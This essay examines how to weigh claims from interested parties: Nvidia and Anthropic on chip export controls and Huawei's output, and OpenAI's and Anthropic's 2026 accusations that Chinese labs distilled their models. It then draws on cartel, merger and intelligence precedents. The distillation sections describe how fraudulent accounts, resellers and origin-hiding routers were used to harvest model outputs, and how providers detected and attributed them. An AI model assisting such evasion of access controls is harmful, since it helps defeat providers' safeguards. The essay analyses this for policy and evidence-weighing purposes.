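Kessler was an interested source too, because his department runs the controls and a low figure made them look effective. But Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reports that he also warned against "a false sense of security" and said that China was "catching up quickly". He would probably have left that out if he had only wanted to praise the controls.

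Later reports suggest that his figure was too low. MEXC News' *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance* relays a Bloomberg story, based on unnamed sources, that said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, twice as many as in 2025. 聯合新聞網's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese report from July 2026, cites the Wall Street Journal for a forecast of about 1.5 million AI chips of all types that year, also double the 2025 total.

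| Source | 2025 | 2026 | What the figure covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kessler | 200,000 at most | No figure | Capacity to produce Ascend chips |
| MEXC News | About 300,000 | About 600,000 | 910C chips |
| 聯合新聞網 | About 750,000 | About 1.5 million | All Huawei AI chips shipped |

The 2025 figures in the last two rows are half the 2026 figures. The estimates may disagree partly because people count different things. Each 910C combines two dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits, so 300,000 chips contain 600,000 dies. The Bloomberg figures also include dies already in stock, while Kessler was describing what Huawei could produce in a year. Anyone who quotes "Huawei's output" without specifying which they mean can choose a number that suits their argument.

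Huang was right that Huawei was growing fast. Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

聯合新聞網 reports that Nvidia's best AI chip has roughly four times the computing power of Huawei's best, and that the research firm Bernstein put China's AI computing power in 2025 at 14% of America's. This estimate may leave out chips that Chinese firms rent abroad, but it would have to leave out a great many for China to be "right behind".

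In September 2026, Huawei announced two chips for the following year. Reporter.gr's *Το σχέδιο της Huawei να γίνει η «Nvidia της Κίνας»* reports that the individual chips Huawei is developing are still less powerful than the best Nvidia chips already on sale, based on the two companies' published specifications. Huawei has also acknowledged that its production capacity is limited. This admission is mildly against its interest, since customers might look elsewhere, although it also gives Huawei an explanation for late deliveries.

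The claim that China was "right behind" was easier to defend for AI models than for chips. Amodei thought people were greatly overstating the threat from DeepSeek, but he still judged its V3 model to be close to American models that were seven to ten months older.

Huang's claim in 2026 that China had "all the chips they need" is the weakest of his statements. In May of that year, Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei's planned output of 750,000 of its new 950PR chips would fall short of demand, and that their price had reportedly risen by about 20%. The claim is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's wish to sell in China, because a country with all the chips it needs wouldn't buy many more.

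By May 2026 Huang was saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen to zero. That does not by itself show how much progress Huawei has made, though it is sometimes read that way, because a seller that two governments keep out of a market will lose share however good its competitors are. Huawei's Eric Xu later claimed that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). By then Nvidia was selling so few AI chips there that Huawei could outsell it without selling many.

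### Whether chips were DeepSeek's main constraint

Anthropic partly misread its evidence for this. Its blog post said that chip restrictions required Chinese companies "to use 2-4x more power" than American ones, which sounds like electricity. The full submission quotes Liang as saying that Chinese companies needed twice the computing power for the same results, and perhaps four times once "data efficiency gaps" were included. More importantly, a chip ban doesn't obviously make anyone's use of data less efficient. Inefficient use of data makes a chip shortage harder to cope with, but the shortage didn't necessarily cause it.

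Liang does support the simpler claim. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes him as saying that the ban on advanced chips held DeepSeek back, and that a lack of money never had. A founder may prefer to blame a shortage rather than his own engineers, but Liang was also telling competitors where his company was weak.

In January, however, Amodei had written that DeepSeek's staff "were not substantially more resource-constrained than US AI companies". Three months later his company called chips the primary constraint. Both statements could be true if his was about the past and the company's was about the future. In that case V3 doesn't show that the controls had already worked, since by his account they had barely affected DeepSeek.

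Anthropic had better evidence in an analysis by Epoch AI, which found that since late 2021 American laboratories had increased the computing power they used for training fivefold each year, and Chinese laboratories threefold. At those rates, the gap would widen by a factor of 4.6 over three years. Anthropic wrote that export controls had "seemingly" caused the Chinese slowdown. But the first broad chip controls came in October 2022, almost a year after Chinese growth had slowed, so they can't have started it. Narrower American restrictions on Huawei, dating from 2019, may have contributed.

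Anthropic also predicted in April 2025 that the controls would force DeepSeek onto less efficient Chinese chips. A year later DeepSeek released V4, which it had optimised for Huawei's Ascend chips. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek's own infrastructure runs on them too. The prediction was at least half right, though the Blackwell traces in V4's weights suggest that DeepSeek still used American chips for training.

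### The forecast of a tenfold cost

Anthropic attributes its forecast about 2027 to a 2024 CNAS report. The reasoning seems to be that the rules would keep China at a fixed level of chip technology while American chips improved. Anthropic says the computing power of American chips doubles about every two years. If China were still limited to chips like Nvidia's 2020 A100, that power would have doubled three and a half times by 2027, making American chips about 11 times as powerful.

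Anthropic's own table suggests a slower pace. The GB200 of 2024 delivered 2.67 times as much computing per watt as the A100, rather than the four times that two doublings would have produced. At that rate, the advantage by 2027 would be about 5.6 times. This shows how sensitive the result is to the trend chosen, but it isn't a corrected forecast, because the cost of training also depends on the price of the chips.

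The forecast also assumed that Chinese developers would have only older, export-compliant chips. By late 2026 they had licences to buy the H200, and at least four of them had used Blackwell chips, in China or abroad. If training in China turns out not to cost ten times as much, Anthropic can fairly say that the government didn't follow its advice. Anthropic also wrote only that costs "could" be ten times higher and gave no probability, so even if the assumed conditions had held, the result might not have shown much about whether the forecast was right.

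Amodei wrote that a billion dollars of trade could be hidden, but that hiding even $10 billion would be hard, and that a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle. Epoch AI's central estimate for smuggling through 2025 is 466,000 chips, worth about $14 billion at the average price in the Super Micro case. The low end of its range would be worth about $6.5 billion. The estimate is uncertain, but it counts against his claim that the controls would stop smuggling on that scale.

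He also wrote that well-enforced controls were "the only thing" that could prevent China from getting millions of chips. If Huawei ships 1.5 million chips in 2026, China may get millions from its own companies, though they would be much weaker than the chips he had in mind.

### Claims that fit any result

DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips for V4 is what both Anthropic and Huang predicted. Anthropic can cite it as proof that the controls are constraining DeepSeek, and Nvidia can cite it as proof that the controls gave Huawei a valuable customer. If both accounts made the move equally likely, it gives no reason to prefer either.

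Counting opposite results in favour of the same conclusion is worse. In the CNBC interview, Wang explained DeepSeek's strong model by saying that Chinese laboratories had more H100s than people thought. He then said that the controls would limit them "on a go-forward basis", according to Zafar's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs*. On this view, a strong Chinese model proves that somebody smuggled chips (or copied an American model), and a weak one proves that the controls work. Either result supports keeping or tightening the controls, so the argument doesn't depend on how good the models are.

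A weak Chinese model and a strong one can't both be evidence for the same claim. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the export controls are working, and that a strong model has a 30% chance of appearing if they are and a 60% chance if they aren't. Seeing a weak model should then raise the reader's estimate that the controls are working to 64%, while seeing a strong one should lower it to 33%.

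A surprisingly good model can still be a reasonable basis for suspecting smuggling. But anyone who suspects it has to look for other evidence that can be checked, such as serial numbers, shipping records or traces in the weights, and should drop or weaken the suspicion if a good search finds nothing. Wang's claim could in principle have been checked this way, but nobody outside DeepSeek had the records.

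Amodei argued that the controls were working because DeepSeek had a mixture of chips. If they weren't, he wrote, it would probably have had "a full fleet of top-of-the-line H100's". To his credit, he named an observation that would have counted against his claim. But the mixture is weak evidence, because a company with 40,000 smuggled H100s and 10,000 legal H20s would also have had one.

Nvidia can make the same mistake, because it can argue for more sales however Huawei performs. If Huawei does well, Nvidia can say that the controls have backfired, and if it does badly, Nvidia can say that there is still time to keep Chinese developers on American chips. Huang has made the first argument in several forms. In 2026 he told an interviewer in Taipei that the restrictions had created opportunities for Huawei and local start-ups, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says US Chip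 Restrictions Helped Chinese AI Companies*.

### What would count against each side

Each firm could avoid the problem by saying, before the results come in, which results would change its mind. The thresholds below are suggestions.

| Claim | What would count against it |
| --- | --- |
| Nvidia: China is right behind in AI | The best Chinese models fall two years or more behind on independent tests |
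| Nvidia: controls speed up Huawei | Chinese firms can buy Nvidia's chips freely, and Huawei's output and performance improve just as fast |
| Anthropic: chips are the main constraint | Chinese developers get far more good chips and their models gain no ground, or one of them matches the best American model with a tenth of the computing power |
| Anthropic: controls widen the gap | China's computing power rises from 14% of America's to more than 20% by 2028 while strict controls are in force |
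| Anthropic: older chips make training ten times dearer | At the end of 2027, training the same model on export-compliant chips costs less than three times as much |

The renewed H20 sales in July 2025 might have tested Nvidia's claim about Huawei, but China's government restricted the imports. 聯合新聞網 reports that senior officials took offence when Lutnick said China would get Nvidia's "fourth best" product, and that regulators privately told companies to stop buying. Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang reportedly warned large AI companies that anyone who refused to use Chinese chips was a traitor.

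If those reports are right, Beijing was determined to support Huawei even when American chips were available, so selling more of them might not have slowed Huawei much. Nvidia could reply that the controls had created that determination. To judge that reply, an analyst would need to know how much the Chinese government was planning, before October 2022, to spend on AI chips. Huawei launched its Ascend series in 2019, three years before the broad controls, but Washington had put Huawei on a trade blacklist that year.

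In 2026, Liang told investors that Chinese AI chips were only two years behind American ones and that the only problem was a lack of production capacity, which he expected to ease considerably in about five years. Both sides could quote him, Anthropic on the shortage and Nvidia on the two-year gap. He wanted the investors' money, so his admission of a shortage is probably more reliable than his estimate of the gap.

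## Accusations of model copying when only the accuser holds the logs

Strong Chinese models may also have benefited from distillation, or training on another model's outputs. In February 2026 OpenAI and then Anthropic accused Chinese laboratories of distilling their models without permission. Both accusers compete with the firms they accuse and say they are victims, and each holds the logs that would prove its case. Outsiders can download DeepSeek's weights and look for traces of Blackwell chips, but they can't check the distillation claims against Anthropic's customer records.

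### What OpenAI and Anthropic alleged

In a memo to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February, OpenAI said it had seen "accounts associated with DeepSeek employees" developing ways round its access restrictions, using third-party routers that hid where requests came from (The News, *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*). It also claimed to know that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs for distillation. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work (Taipei Times, 2026).

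Anthropic gave more detail on 23 February in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. The post lists DeepSeek first but attributes less than 1% of the exchanges to it and nearly four fifths to MiniMax.

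A longer report that September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), accuses seven Chinese laboratories, including the original three.

| Laboratory | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic in February | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic in September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
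| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| SenseTime | Not named | No figure |

The September counts cover periods of different lengths, so they don't show which laboratory copied most. They may also overstate how much training data the laboratories collected. Anthropic says that over ten days Moonshot secretly sent Claude almost 300,000 requests from Moonshot's customers and presented the answers as the work of its own Kimi model. By Anthropic's account, Moonshot saved at least some of those exchanges for training, but it was also using Claude to serve its customers.

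### What account, network and timing records can show

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) sorts the signals that a model's owner can see into identity, network, behaviour and prompts.

- Identity records include email addresses, payment cards and access keys. A shared card can link two accounts to each other, but it may not reveal who is behind them, because resellers open accounts with false names and stolen cards.
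- Network records show where a request came from. An address at a laboratory's office would be strong evidence against the laboratory. An address at a reseller in Singapore shows only that the reseller passed the request on.
- Behaviour includes timing. Accounts that start, stop and change models together are probably under common control. Anthropic says that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the release. Ordinary developers also rush to try new models, so this is better evidence of coordination than of who was coordinating.
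- Prompts can suggest a purpose. Few customers need Claude to write out the reasoning behind thousands of finished answers, but somebody assembling training data might.

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so those accounts look suspicious only as a group. The allegation against Alibaba, by contrast, describes a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day from about 3,500 accounts. That is one exchange per account every 100 seconds, day and night, which is more than almost anyone types.

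Treating accounts as a group can lead to overcounting. Anthropic says one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Attributing all of such a network's traffic to one laboratory would overstate how much distillation that laboratory did, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it separated the distillation requests from the others.

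### How far the published evidence goes

The accusations combine four claims:

1. The accounts broke the American company's terms of service.
2. A named laboratory ran them.
3. The laboratory trained its models on the outputs.
4. That training explains how capable its models are.

The evidence for a breach of terms is good. Anthropic wrote the terms and can see when someone uses a false identity or a stolen key to get round them. CNAS also found evidence of the resale trade that doesn't depend on Anthropic's logs. The leading seller of Claude access on Chinese shopping platforms had completed more than 50,000 transactions, and an internet scan found resale software concentrated in Hong Kong and Singapore. The disclosure is also mildly against Anthropic's interest, since it means barred users got past its checks many millions of times.

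A user can break a company's terms without breaking chip rules. CNAS wrote in June 2026 that the Commerce Department did not treat use of a model over a network as a controlled item. The fake identities and stolen cards may be crimes under other laws.

Anthropic's evidence about who ran the accounts is harder to judge. It says that request metadata, the technical details sent with each request, led it to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the activity with the company's public product plans. In Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, expressed "high confidence" in the attribution. Anthropic hasn't said publicly whether the metadata included a researcher's work email, which would explain his confidence, or matched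 only a city and a job, which would fit many other people.

One part of the September case against MiniMax looks weak. Anthropic says that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, and that the reseller offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which suggests that it exists to collect the models' answers. But an ordinary reseller might also offer only those models, because Chinese customers can buy Chinese models directly.

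OpenAI's memo gives some support to the accusation against DeepSeek, since OpenAI has its own logs. But Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other laboratories and that unnamed industry partners saw the same actors in some cases, so the two companies may not have reached their conclusions independently. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), published the same day as Anthropic's post, adds little to the case against any laboratory, because Anthropic and OpenAI helped found the forum, an industry body.

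Some accounts of this evidence also leave out qualifications. CNAS says that Google described similar activity without explicitly identifying who was responsible, but later in the same paper says that Google, like the other two companies, attributed its campaigns to particular Chinese entities. In written testimony to the House Select Committee, Mahmood includes Google among the companies that have accused Chinese firms.

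Anthropic's logs normally end when an answer leaves its servers, so they can't directly show what a laboratory did with the answer. In February Anthropic had to infer training from the kinds of prompts it saw. In September it went further, reporting that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs. If a customer asks Claude for code that feeds saved Claude answers into a new model, the request itself is a record of the training and would be strong evidence. Anthropic also says flatly that Alibaba used Claude's answers to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but doesn't say whether it has the same kind of record for them.

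The claim about Moonshot's customers is easier for outsiders to check. Anyone who saved Kimi's answers during those ten days could compare them with Claude's, and the routing services that carried some of the traffic have records too. Inventing this claim would therefore have been riskier for Anthropic.

A reader can find most of this persuasive and still doubt the conclusion about capability. Suppose the reader gives the breach a probability of 95%, the attribution 85% if there was a breach, and training 80% if the attribution is right. The probability that the laboratory trained on Claude's answers is then about 65%. If the reader also gives a 30% chance that such training explains the model's strength, the probability of the whole chain falls to 19%. These figures are illustrative, but newspaper summaries often skip the steps between the accounts and the model's strength.

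### Replies from China and findings in Washington

DeepSeek and its parent High-Flyer did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo. Liu reports in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* that DeepSeek had still not commented publicly on OpenAI's accusations when Anthropic made its own. Alibaba did not respond immediately in September either, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

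This silence is weak evidence of guilt, because guilty and innocent laboratories both have reasons to say nothing. If a guilty laboratory denied the accusation, Anthropic could publish logs in response. The managers of an innocent one may not know what every employee did with a resold account, and they can't rebut records they haven't seen.

Others replied on the laboratories' behalf. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, as saying that distillation was common across the industry and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder". Less than three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime too. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) also calls distillation a widely accepted technique. That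 is true, and Anthropic agrees, but the technique's acceptance doesn't answer the allegation about false accounts.

The US government sided with the companies on 23 April, when a memorandum from the White House science office found that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Anthropic had used the phrase "industrial-scale campaigns" two months earlier. That doesn't prove that officials relied on Anthropic, and they may have had their own intelligence. But CNAS says the government lacks the detailed view that only companies have, so officials probably relied a good deal on company logs. Outside experts also relied on company material. In her Senate testimony that month, Toner (2026) cites documents from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

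These findings also don't show that the Chinese state was responsible. Anthropic acknowledged it had no evidence of direct coordination by the Chinese government, according to Particle News' *Anthropic alleges DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax ran 24,000 fake accounts*. CNAS thought the campaigns were "possibly coordinated" because three companies had used similar methods. A simpler explanation is that the companies used the same resellers. Anthropic's September report says some of the accounts Alibaba used also passed on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

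An accuser's silence can also mislead people. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent Chinese laboratories copy because they lack the data that large technology companies collect from their other businesses. It infers from Anthropic's silence about the large companies that Anthropic had not caught them copying. Anthropic has since accused two of them, Alibaba and Xiaomi. If those accusations are right, Anthropic may have been silent earlier only because it was still investigating.

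### How much copying contributes

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI assessed the February figures in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published on Interconnects. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model and probably came from a small team that much of the company didn't know about. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens. His own team used 20 billion tokens of example answers to refine its Olmo 3 model, so he accepted that this many tokens could meaningfully improve a model.

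Lambert still didn't consider copying a crucial factor. Using another model's answers well is itself a research problem, and training on them sometimes makes the new model worse. The best models also depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts. Lambert has a stake in the question, since his team also trains on synthetic data and a crackdown could hurt it, but he shows his assumptions and others can change them.

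CNAS used Lambert's token estimate to reach a more worrying conclusion. It said that even if the total were divided among three laboratories, each share would exceed by "orders of magnitude" the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. A third of the total is 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as much. But DeepSeek collected far less than a third. By Lambert's method, its 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.8 billion tokens, which is less than the R1 fine-tuning data.

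The September figures are much larger. DeepSeek's alleged exchanges in two weeks of July were 80 times its February total, so Lambert's "negligible" may no longer apply to DeepSeek, though the new figures include exchanges that served its customers. If Alibaba's alleged exchanges were as long as Lambert assumed, they would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens.

The number of tokens doesn't measure how much a Chinese model gained from copying. According to CNAS, measuring that would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied answers. Outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and the experiment could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Test scores are also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in coding and science than in abstract puzzles, but that might reflect copying or just what Chinese developers chose to work on.

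CNAS argues that if copying didn't help these companies, it would be "a remarkable strategic error" for them to do so much of it. That is reasonable evidence they expected a benefit, but the expected benefit needn't have been large, because buying answers from resellers is cheap compared with building a data centre.

Anthropic could narrow this uncertainty without revealing customer data. It says that in its own experiments distillation produced "significant uplift" with fewer exchanges than the Chinese laboratories took, but it gives no figures. It could publish the size of the gains but not the method, since describing the method might help copiers.

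### Whether copying supports chip controls

Anthropic's February post says that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, so strong Chinese models don't show that export controls on chips have failed. It also says that copying at scale requires advanced chips, so the controls limit copying as well.

Just Security cites the American developers' disclosures when it says it is "now clear" that Chinese efficiency gains did not rest on engineering alone, but the evidence doesn't establish that much about Chinese progress.

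The claim that copying needs chips is partly right. Claude writes its answers on hardware that Anthropic and its cloud suppliers run, so collecting them uses hardly any Chinese computing power, but the copier needs chips to train a model on those answers. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, by a common rule of thumb. At that rate, one pass through 400 billion tokens with a model like DeepSeek's V3, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, would take about 71,000 GPU hours on H800s running at 35% of their rated speed. The cluster that trained V3 could do that in a day and a half, less than 3% of the time the original training took.

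Chip controls would do little to stop a laboratory that already has a good model from imitating Claude's answers. They would do more to limit reinforcement learning, because most of the computing goes into generating the model's own attempts. Anthropic's argument is much stronger for this kind of training, including when a laboratory uses Claude to grade its model's attempts.

Chip export controls also give laboratories a reason to copy. Lambert describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power, and CNAS says it lets Chinese developers use less of their own limited supply. Anthropic says copying undermines the controls. The more Chinese progress comes from copying, the less the controls alone have achieved, even if they have made chips scarce.

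A person can reject Anthropic's argument and still support its policy. Lambert thinks that fully preventing distillation is almost impossible and that restricting GPU sales would have far more effect.

### How a neutral examiner could see the logs

Anthropic wrote in February that it was publishing its post on distillation "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome". The post contains Anthropic's conclusions and an approximation of one prompt, but no logs. In September the company published web domains and a network address for a group of fake dating apps, but nothing similar for distillation.

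Anthropic has good reasons for some of its caution about releasing evidence. Publishing technical details would show the accused laboratories how they were detected. The logs also contain other people's secrets. Anthropic says these include working credentials, passed through DeepSeek, for a Russian government database. The US Stored Communications Act also limits what providers may disclose about their customers.

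An examiner working under a confidentiality agreement could avoid most of these problems. CNAS proposes that companies share hashes of suspicious signals, which are short codes calculated from data that let two companies find a match without showing each other the original. A fuller examination could use the same idea:

1. Anthropic gives the examiner a hash of the complete log files before she starts. Any later change to the files would change the code.
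2. She works at Anthropic's offices, with code numbers in place of names and cards. She chooses a random sample of accounts and reads prompts only from those.
3. She buys access from the same resellers, sends requests like the suspicious ones, and asks Anthropic's analysts to say who sent them. This shows how often they blame a laboratory for somebody else's traffic.
4. OpenAI and the cloud companies hash their own account records with a secret key that she supplies, so that she can look for the same operators elsewhere. Without the key, anyone could recover ordinary internet addresses by hashing all 4.3 billion of them.
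5. The accused laboratory can answer with its own records, such as a list of its training data.
6. She publishes a separate finding on the breach, the attribution and the training, with the error rate but not the detection methods.

The error rate matters because laboratories share resellers with many other customers. Suppose Anthropic recognises 95% of a laboratory's accounts and wrongly attributes 1% of other customers' accounts to it. If the laboratory owns one in ten of a reseller's accounts, 91% of the attributions will be right, but if it owns one in a hundred, only 49% will be right.

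The examiner should also ask Amazon for records. CNAS reports that when customers use Claude through Amazon's cloud, Amazon promises not to share their inputs and outputs with Anthropic. Amazon therefore holds logs that Anthropic can't have edited. But Amazon owns shares in Anthropic, so it would be a friendly witness.

American laboratories could also need such a procedure when they are accused. In August 2026, members of Congress complained in a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) that OpenAI had "yet to release the relevant logs" of a security incident that it had failed to detect for several days. OpenAI controlled the evidence in that case too, although it was the company under suspicion.

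## How courts, regulators and inspectors treat interested testimony

Competition authorities, intelligence agencies and nuclear inspectors have long relied on interested witnesses. Their practices would help an examiner judge Anthropic's logs or Nvidia's sales records, though each practice depends on powers or conditions that may be missing in AI.

### When one firm accuses another of joining a cartel

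A cartel is an agreement between competitors, usually secret, to do something like raise prices together. Its members know the most about it, so the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, often has to use one member's account against the others.

In 1994 the European Commission fined 19 makers of cartonboard, a packaging material, for fixing prices. One of them, the Stora group, had told investigators that the companies' managing directors discussed prices at a regular conference. Enso-Gutzeit, a Finnish producer, had attended but denied that anyone discussed prices in front of its representatives. In *Enso-Gutzeit OY v Commission of the European Communities* (1998), the Court of First Instance, then the EU's lower court, annulled the decision against Enso-Gutzeit and its fine of 3.25 million ECU, the forerunner of the euro.

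Several firms that had attended the meetings disputed Stora's account, so the court wouldn't accept it without other evidence. The Commission offered a statement from a former manager at Feldmühle, a Stora subsidiary. But Stora had compiled its account from its subsidiaries' answers, including Feldmühle's, so the manager was one of its sources. The court therefore refused to count his statement as extra support.

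Stora had also stated its "understanding" that Enso-Gutzeit heard the results of a smaller group's meetings. The court gave this no weight because Stora didn't explain why it believed this.

The Commission had also called two firms' price rises similar, at 8% and 8.5%, but the court calculated that the first was £50 on a list price of £800, or 6.25%. The court considered all the evidence together, as EU law requires, and still found it insufficient.

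The same court gave much more weight to a confession in 2004, in a case about steel pipes for the oil industry. Mr Verluca, who chaired a subsidiary of the French pipe maker Vallourec, told the Commission that European and Japanese producers had agreed to stay out of each other's home markets. The court found him particularly credible for several reasons:

- He spoke for the company and had a professional duty to protect its interests, so he was unlikely to confess lightly.
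- He had been at the meetings he described.
- He answered in writing and had time to think. By then he had known for more than 18 months that the Commission held his papers.
- The Commission was already investigating Vallourec, and he admitted more than those papers proved.

Even so, the court wanted corroboration because the Japanese firms denied the agreement, though less than it would have wanted for a weaker witness. If other evidence confirmed that the agreement existed and supported some of the details, his word might be enough to prove the rest.

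That other evidence included Vallourec's internal notes from 1990. Verluca had written some of them himself, and the court accepted that this reduced their value as evidence against other companies. But the notes were six years older than his confession, so nobody could have made up the agreement in 1996 to please investigators.

Nippon, a Japanese producer and one of the accused, provided better support. Verluca had listed a meeting in Cannes on 16 March 1994. Nippon told the Commission that its manager for steel tube exports had travelled to Cannes from 14 to 17 March, and it couldn't explain the trip, since it had no customers there. This was good evidence that Nippon attended the meeting, but not of what the companies agreed.

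The Japanese firms argued that the Europeans had confessed to a lesser offence to distract the Commission from a worse one, dividing Europe among themselves. The court didn't believe it. A company that tried this would risk handing over evidence of its second offence and losing any large reduction in its fine.

The objection is harder to dismiss when a confession earns a reward. The EU's General Court recounted in 2011 that the chemical company Degussa had reported a hydrogen peroxide cartel to the European Commission in November 2002 and applied for immunity or a lower fine. A successful applicant can avoid a fine while its competitors pay theirs. Anyone weighing such an admission should find out what the firm received for it and what it would lose if caught lying.

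Under these cases, a witness should describe what he saw, and the accuser should find support from another source. This protects an innocent firm from a competitor's story that nobody can test. However, Stora and Vallourec were describing an industry they had taken part in. An American AI laboratory that accuses a reseller in Singapore usually saw no part of the sale, so its claim is closer to Stora's "understanding" than to Verluca's confession.

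The European Commission had powers that outsiders to the chip trade lack. In April 1991, for example, its officials searched cartonboard companies' offices without warning. An official deciding which warehouse to inspect can also act on much less evidence than the court, which gives the accused the benefit of any doubt because a fine may follow.

### Facts from rivals, but not their verdicts

American officials who review mergers often talk to the merging companies' competitors. The U.S. Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission explained in their *Horizontal Merger Guidelines* (2010) why they treated these competitors' views with caution. If a merged company raises its prices, its customers lose, but its rivals gain because they can charge more too. A rival might therefore welcome a harmful merger or complain about one that would make the merged firm a tougher competitor.

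The agencies used relevant facts from rivals but did not routinely rely on rivals' overall views of a merger. They made an exception where the merger would hurt both rivals and customers. For example, a merged network might become large enough to cut off its competitors' users.

Customers weren't automatically trustworthy witnesses either. A customer may support a merger that raises its own costs if its competitors' costs rise by more. A large cloud company could support an expensive export rule for the same reason.

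The guidelines also preferred documents that a firm had written in the normal course of business, particularly ones managers had based decisions on, to those it had prepared for the review. A chip maker's internal forecast of Chinese demand, which it used to order parts, would be better evidence than an estimate it wrote for a Senate hearing.

An official following the merger approach would use Anthropic's information about how well the H20 generates text and set aside its view that Washington should ban the chip. Some claims are harder to sort. "DeepSeek employees ran these accounts" is a conclusion that Anthropic drew from its logs, though it is worded as a fact, so the official would ask for the logs.

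In December 2023, the agencies replaced the 2010 text with new Merger Guidelines, under which they still prefer ordinary business records to testimony from employees with an interest in the outcome. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that the new guidelines remained in use in 2026 and describes how officials handled a claim that suited the firms making it.

Fairfield Medical Center, a hospital group in Ohio, lost more than $37 million on its operations in 2025 and wanted to sell itself to a local competitor, OhioHealth. American law sometimes allows an otherwise unlawful merger if the firm for sale is failing and has no better buyer. The Federal Trade Commission questioned how thoroughly Fairfield had looked for other buyers and asked it to search again. Several buyers made offers, and in September 2026 a hospital group with no hospital in the county announced that it was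 taking over Fairfield. The commission didn't have to decide whether Fairfield had been honest about its first search, because it could ask for another.

That approach worked because Fairfield needed approval for its sale. A Chinese developer accused of distillation needs nothing from American merger officials and can ignore their questions. The approach also assumes that officials know what each rival wants. Nvidia and Anthropic now do business together, so which side either company favors may depend on the claim.

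### Grading the source and the report separately

NATO intelligence services grade reports with a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the credibility of the particular report. The system grew out of a British naval one.

| Source | Report |
| --- | --- |
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
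| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: can't be judged | 6: can't be judged |

An analyst has to grade the source's record separately from how well the report fits what other people know. The separation is meant to keep analysts from accepting a bad report because they trust its source, or automatically discarding a true one because they don't.

Iraqi exiles got past this kind of checking before the 2003 war. One of them, an engineer code-named Curveball, arrived in Germany in 1999, sought asylum and said he had worked on mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. German intelligence passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports from him. Secretary of State Colin Powell described the laboratories to the United Nations Security Council in February 2003. In 2005 a presidential commission found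 that virtually all the American intelligence on the laboratories had come from Curveball and that he was a fabricator. In 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had lied because he wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein.

The Germans hadn't let American intelligence officers question the Iraqi defector known as Curveball, and the Defense Intelligence Agency hadn't tried to establish whether he was truthful. A source like that belongs under F, the grade for sources whose reliability can't be judged. The almost 100 reports of his claims didn't make him more credible, because they all came from him.

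A second source, a former Iraqi officer, seemed to confirm Curveball's account. The Iraqi National Congress, an exile group that wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam, had introduced him to American intelligence. In May 2002 the agency warned that he was a fabricator too, but it didn't withdraw his earlier report, which Powell used. American investigators found no sign that the exile group had influenced Curveball, but both men had something to gain from telling Americans that Iraq was dangerous. Sources with a shared interest can tell the same false story without coordinating, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

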